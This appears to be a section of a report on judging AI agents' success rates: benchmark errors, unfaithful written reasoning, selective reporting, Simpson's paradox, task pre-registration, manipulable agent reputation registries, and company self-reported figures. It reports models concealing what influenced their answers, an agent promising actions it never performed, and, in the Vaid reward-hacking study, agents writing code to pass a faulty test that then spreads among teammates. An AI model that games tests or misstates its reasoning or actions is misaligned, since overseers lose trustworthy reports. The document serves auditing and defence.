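The models made different kinds of errors. Mistral-Large-3 often got data wrong, including refund calculations, so a tool that computes the amount might help. GPT-5 sometimes promised an action after the customer had agreed to it but never made the tool call. The benchmark may have caused some of these failures, because the simulated customer occasionally ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, leaving the agent no chance to carry it out.

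Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents passed tasks down a hierarchy. In some hierarchies, longer chains of delegation led to more authorization violations even though the agents completed more tasks. An operator that published only the completion rate would have reported an improvement despite the additional violations.

### Whether written reasoning explains a choice

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but Pan and colleagues warn that this text can be "unfaithful to the process that produced the conclusion", even when the answer is correct. They would count a correct answer after invalid reasoning as a failure, because the same reasoning may lead to a wrong answer next time.

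In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how faithfully models' stated reasoning reflects what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

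Both models are now old, and the percentages may differ for current ones. The method is still useful to an auditor, who can change one piece of information in a copy of the run and see whether the decision changes. If an airline's agent approves a frequent flyer's refund request and refuses an otherwise identical request from a customer without that status, the status affected the decision, whatever reasons the agent wrote down. The auditor needs several runs of each version, as with the search for a cause.

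Written reasoning can still help an investigator. If an agent writes that it will skip the identity check to save time, the investigator has a strong reason to examine that check. But it shows little if the agent writes no such sentence. An explanation such as Anthropic's, that Claude expected another confirmation page, is still an interpretation if it rests only on what the model wrote.

### Work graded by hand

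For open-ended work, such as a research plan, no database holds the correct final state, so an experienced person has to judge the quality. Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results against the requirements it uses for employees. In the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% still means a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

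The requirements a model meets may also be the easy ones. Models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. When Epoch asked for a graphic in its usual style and supplied many examples, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one.

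*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six newer models. Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees. A buyer who relied on the index would not have known that the leading models' work fell short of this standard.

This result depends partly on how Epoch chooses the tasks, since it had already removed a basic charting task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably at the first attempt. The tasks and the standard also come from one organisation, so a company with different work should grade a sample of its own tasks.

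Hand grading is slow, but letting a model grade its own work is risky. GPT-6 Astra mistook the effect of its own badly chosen limit for a finding, and it might have repeated the mistake if it had graded that experiment.

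## Performance figures reported by agents, vendors and platforms

An operator can publish a misleading success rate even if every record behind it is true and every verdict is correct. Suppose an airline's agent handles 1,000 refund requests and completes 800 of them. A website that compares agents asks for signed records, and the airline submits all 800 successes but only 50 of the 200 failures:

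```
true rate      = 800 / 1,000      = 80%
published rate = 800 / (800 + 50) = 94%
```

The signatures are all valid, because nobody altered the records the website received. If the airline had submitted only 8 failures, the published rate would be 99%.

The airline might justify leaving out the other 150 failures by classing them as internal tests, duplicate requests or conversations that the customer abandoned, and for some of them this may be correct. A buyer can't check every exclusion, but can ask how many runs the airline started, how many it excluded, and whether it wrote the exclusion rules before it knew the results.

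### Easy and hard tasks

Even complete logs can put two agents in the wrong order if the agents do different work. Suppose agent A mostly handles simple refunds, while agent B mostly handles bookings that involve several airlines:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 855 of 900 (95%) | 291 of 300 (97%) |
| Hard tasks | 50 of 100 (50%) | 420 of 700 (60%) |
| All tasks | 905 of 1,000 (90.5%) | 711 of 1,000 (71.1%) |

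Agent B is better at both kinds of task, but its overall rate is almost 20 percentage points lower. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. For the same reason, an operator can raise its agent's overall rate by passing hard tasks to staff.

A buyer can correct for the difference by applying both agents' rates to the same mix of tasks, preferably the buyer's own. If 80% of the buyer's tasks are easy, the expected rates are:

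```
A: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86.0%
B: 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 60% = 89.6%
```

The correction works only if somebody sorts the tasks by difficulty before the results are in. If A's operator afterwards reclassified its 45 failed easy tasks as hard, A would have a 100% success rate on easy tasks. A fixed rule, such as "more than one airline on the booking", is harder to manipulate in this way than a judgement of difficulty. One agent's hard tasks may still be harder than the other's, so assigning tasks at random is fairer.

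### Registering tasks before the result

An outside party can expose missing results if it learns of each task before anyone knows how the task will end. Leading medical journals introduced a similar rule in 2005, when they began to require researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients. For agents, it could work like this:

1. Before the agent starts, the operator sends the outside party a task number, a salted hash of the instructions, the type of task, the agent's version and a deadline.
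2. The outside party timestamps the registration and publishes the number of tasks registered so far.
3. When the agent has finished, the operator submits the result under the same task number.
4. After the deadline, the outside party counts every task without a result as a failure.

In the airline example, the outside party would hold 1,000 registrations and 850 results. It would count the 150 missing runs as failures and publish a success rate of 80%, so the airline would gain nothing by withholding its 150 failures. If an outage might have destroyed some results, the outside party could instead publish the range in which the true rate must lie, from 80% if all the missing runs failed to 95% if they all succeeded.

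A dishonest operator could still run the agent first and register the task only if the run succeeded. This is harder if the customer or the payment company registers the request, because the operator can't choose which tasks to register. An operator could also run the same agent under ten names and advertise the one with the best record. If the agent's true success rate is 80% and each name has 50 tasks, the best of the ten will have a success rate of about 88% on average, just by luck. The outside party therefore has to link all the names to one owner.

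Registration also doesn't prove that a task was real. An accomplice could pose as a customer, ask for a refund and confirm that it arrived, and the records would all match. The airline would need 1,000 invented successes on top of its 1,000 real tasks to raise its success rate from 80% to 90%. These would cost $10 at one cent each, but $2,000 if a marketplace charged a $2 commission on each.

### What a platform can and can't see

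A marketplace that handles all requests can record them automatically. The performance figures it publishes are platform-reported, whereas figures computed from data that the agent or its operator supplied are self-reported. A platform can also record events that are never reported to the agent, such as a customer disputing the charge or hiring a different agent for the same job the next day.

In a study of sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic counted a session as successful if the user achieved their goal and there was evidence of it, such as passing tests or code saved to the project. Few operators could collect such evidence across so many customers. But saved code shows only that the user accepted it at the time, and it might still fail a month later.

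Ratings have the same problem. A platform that asks for a rating when the conversation closes can collect five stars for a promised refund that never arrives, because the customer doesn't expect the money for another week. Asking again after two weeks would catch some of these cases.

Many customers never complain. If one in four customers with a failed refund complains, the airline's 200 failures produce 50 complaints. A platform that counts every run without a complaint as a success would then report a success rate of 95%.

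The platform also decides what to count, and it may earn a commission when its agents look reliable. Suppose the customer left within a minute in 100 of the 200 failures. If the platform stops counting those conversations, the rate rises from 80% to 89% without any change in the agent. When a platform changes a definition, it should recalculate the older figures so that readers can compare them with the new ones.

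### Public reputation registries

Some developers want agents' reputations recorded in public registries that no single company controls. One such design is ERC-8004, a standard for programs on Ethereum and similar blockchains. It defines separate registries for agents' identities, ratings of agents and independent checks of their work.

The rules in *ERC-8004* on who may rate an agent have changed. In the first draft (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent that accepted a task had to authorise its client to rate it. The blockchain recorded this authorisation, so a reader could have counted the tasks that never received a rating. But the agent could have refused to authorise clients who seemed likely to complain.

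In a later draft on Ethereum's standards site, the client submits the agent's signed permission with the rating, so an unused permission leaves no public record. According to the draft, someone with many fake identities could still inflate an agent's score.

The version in use since January 2026 doesn't require permission. Anyone except the agent's owner or an authorised operator can rate it, so agents can't choose their reviewers, but an owner can open a new account and post a rating from there. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all the registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

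| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and at least one listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal of flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
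| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts were first funded by the same source. This is a clue but not proof, because a company may legitimately fund many users' accounts. It is harder to find a legitimate explanation for the lack of evidence behind the ratings. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that customers normally use to pay these agents.

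The registry can summarise an agent's ratings as a plain average, and it places almost no limit on the size of a rating. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single new rating can move the average to any target:

```
new rating = (n + 1) × target − n × m
```

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Restricting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but most agents have so few ratings that a single perfect score can still raise their average noticeably. For example, an agent with four ratings averaging 88 would rise above 90 after one rating of 100.

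The average may also be meaningless, because reviewers use the same field for different quantities. Some entered scores out of 100, others entered 1 for yes or 0 for no, and several hundred ratings on Base were revenue figures averaging about 1,640. Even among ratings labelled "review", some reviewers seem to have used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one.

The designers expected outside services to select trustworthy reviewers and did not intend the raw average as a finished score, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services don't exist yet. The sums are small so far. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments that the researchers could attribute to it, which was still 259 times the cost of manipulating its score.

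Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a payment or a verified task, using the median rating instead of the average, and limiting the influence of accounts with the same funder. Tying ratings to payments would help, but accomplices could still pay each other and then return the money. Independent checks of agents' work would be better evidence, but the registry for recording them was not yet in use on these blockchains when the study ended.

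### Figures that companies publish about themselves

Waymo's driverless taxis were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo did the analysis itself, but it doesn't control all the evidence. Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, which publishes the reports, so outsiders can compare them with Waymo's own list. The police and the other driver may also have records of a crash.

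NHTSA's crash reports don't include the total miles driven, so outsiders need Waymo's mileage to calculate a crash rate. They also need a rate for human drivers, which is harder to establish because many minor crashes never reach the police. In earlier studies, Waymo's researchers raised the human rate to allow for this. If a third of the crashes in the human figure came from such an adjustment, removing it would raise Waymo's rate from 18% to 27% of the human rate, and the headline figure would fall from 82% to 73% fewer crashes. The mix of road types also affects the comparison, just as the mix of easy and hard refunds does.

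Outsiders can check much less of Anthropic's figure for its own use of AI. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's models. To trust the comparison, readers would need to know whether the same model rated both months, since a newer model might give the same work higher ratings.

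A share of work also depends on the unit used to measure it. If Claude led 26 tasks of one hour each and people led 74 tasks of 40 hours each, Claude would have led 26% of the tasks but less than 1% of the hours. The Decoder describes a similar gap in another of Anthropic's measures. The company's code output had risen eightfold, but Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. The median estimate in a staff survey was fourfold.

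Outsiders can at least test how well a model rates work. METR compared Claude's estimates of task times with known times from an earlier study of developers, and Anthropic reports that the two correlated. But the correlation would be just as strong if Claude had doubled every estimate, so readers also need to know the average error. The test covered only time estimates, not judgements about who led the work.

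METR later examined Anthropic's progress more directly, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't repeat the calculation. METR does not accept payment for such work, but Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them.

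| Figure | Who counted | Compared with | Can outsiders recompute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: 82% fewer injury crashes | Waymo, which also has to report crashes to NHTSA | An estimated human crash rate per mile | Partly, using Waymo's mileage |
| Anthropic: Claude led 26% of research and development work | Anthropic's models | All of the company's AI research and development work | No |
| METR: about twice the previous pace | METR, from Anthropic's data | Anthropic's earlier pace | No, because of the redactions |

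The wording of a figure can mislead even when the figure is sound. In a public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which a member of the public could reasonably have taken to mean 1.3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. According to that version, the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators.

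A company may want a high figure when it sells its models and a low one when it reports on their risks, so readers can't assume that all self-reported figures err in the same direction. The direction of the error matters when a company is close to a limit it has set for itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from its models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

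### What happens when a measure earns a reward

A measure often becomes less reliable once money or approval depends on it (Goodhart's law). If an airline pays a vendor for each complaint the vendor's agent closes, the agent will probably close more complaints, but customers may not get more refunds.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test. A success rate based on the tests would therefore rank every agent that cheated successfully above every honest one.

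When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions included this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 when they did not.

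Cheating then spread through the shared record of the team's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also added an AI reviewer. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. For one model, GPT-4.1, a note that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44%.

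The results varied by model and by setting. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. The percentages may not apply to agents in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test.

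When a company's agents reuse each other's accepted work, one cheat that gets accepted could raise the completion rate for weeks, and the log would accurately record that the tests had passed. The operator can look for this by keeping a second set of tests that neither the agents nor their vendor can see. If the pass rate rises from 80% to 95% on the visible tests but stays at 80% on the hidden ones, the agents have probably learned to pass the tests without getting better at the work. The operator should also count agents' reports of faulty tests separately from failures, so that an honest report doesn't lower an agent's score.

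### The case for self-reporting

Self-reported figures take little effort to produce and cover far more than outsiders can examine. METR needed 11 weeks and about 15 interviews to assess one company, whereas an operator's software can count every run each night. For some questions, there is hardly any other source. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that public information on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

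Operators also tend to learn of problems first. An airline can notice on Monday morning that refunds have been failing since Sunday's software update, while an outside auditor might not find out until the end of the quarter. To encourage early reporting, US aviation has a confidential system, run by NASA, that gives pilots some protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes.

A reader can usually treat the number of self-reported failures as a minimum. Reported successes need outside checks, but a small random sample can often reveal false ones. Suppose an operator reports 20 of its failures as successes among 1,000 registered tasks. An auditor who checks 100 randomly chosen tasks against independent records has an 88% chance of catching at least one of the 20. The operator must not know in advance which tasks the auditor will choose.

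### What to publish beside a rate

A reader needs these facts to interpret a published success rate:

- what counted as success, and who or what judged it
- how many tasks the agent started, and how many had no result or were left out
- who registered the tasks, and whether they did so before the results were known
- the period and the versions of the agent, with any change of definition
- separate counts for easy and hard tasks, sorted by a rule fixed in advance
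- who supplied the data, and what share an outsider checked against independent records
- who earns money if the figure is high
- how well a trivial method would have done

Zhao asks for a comparison with a trivial baseline when an operator cites an evaluation. If 78% of refund requests are valid, for example, a script that approves every request is right 78% of the time, so an agent that is right 80% of the time adds very little.

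The airline could put most of this in a short statement: "In March 2026, the payment company registered 1,000 refund requests as they arrived. Version 2.4 of our agent completed 800, of which 620 were for simple bookings. It failed on 50, and we have no result for the other 150, which we count as failures. An outside auditor compared 100 randomly chosen requests with the bank's records and found two errors."
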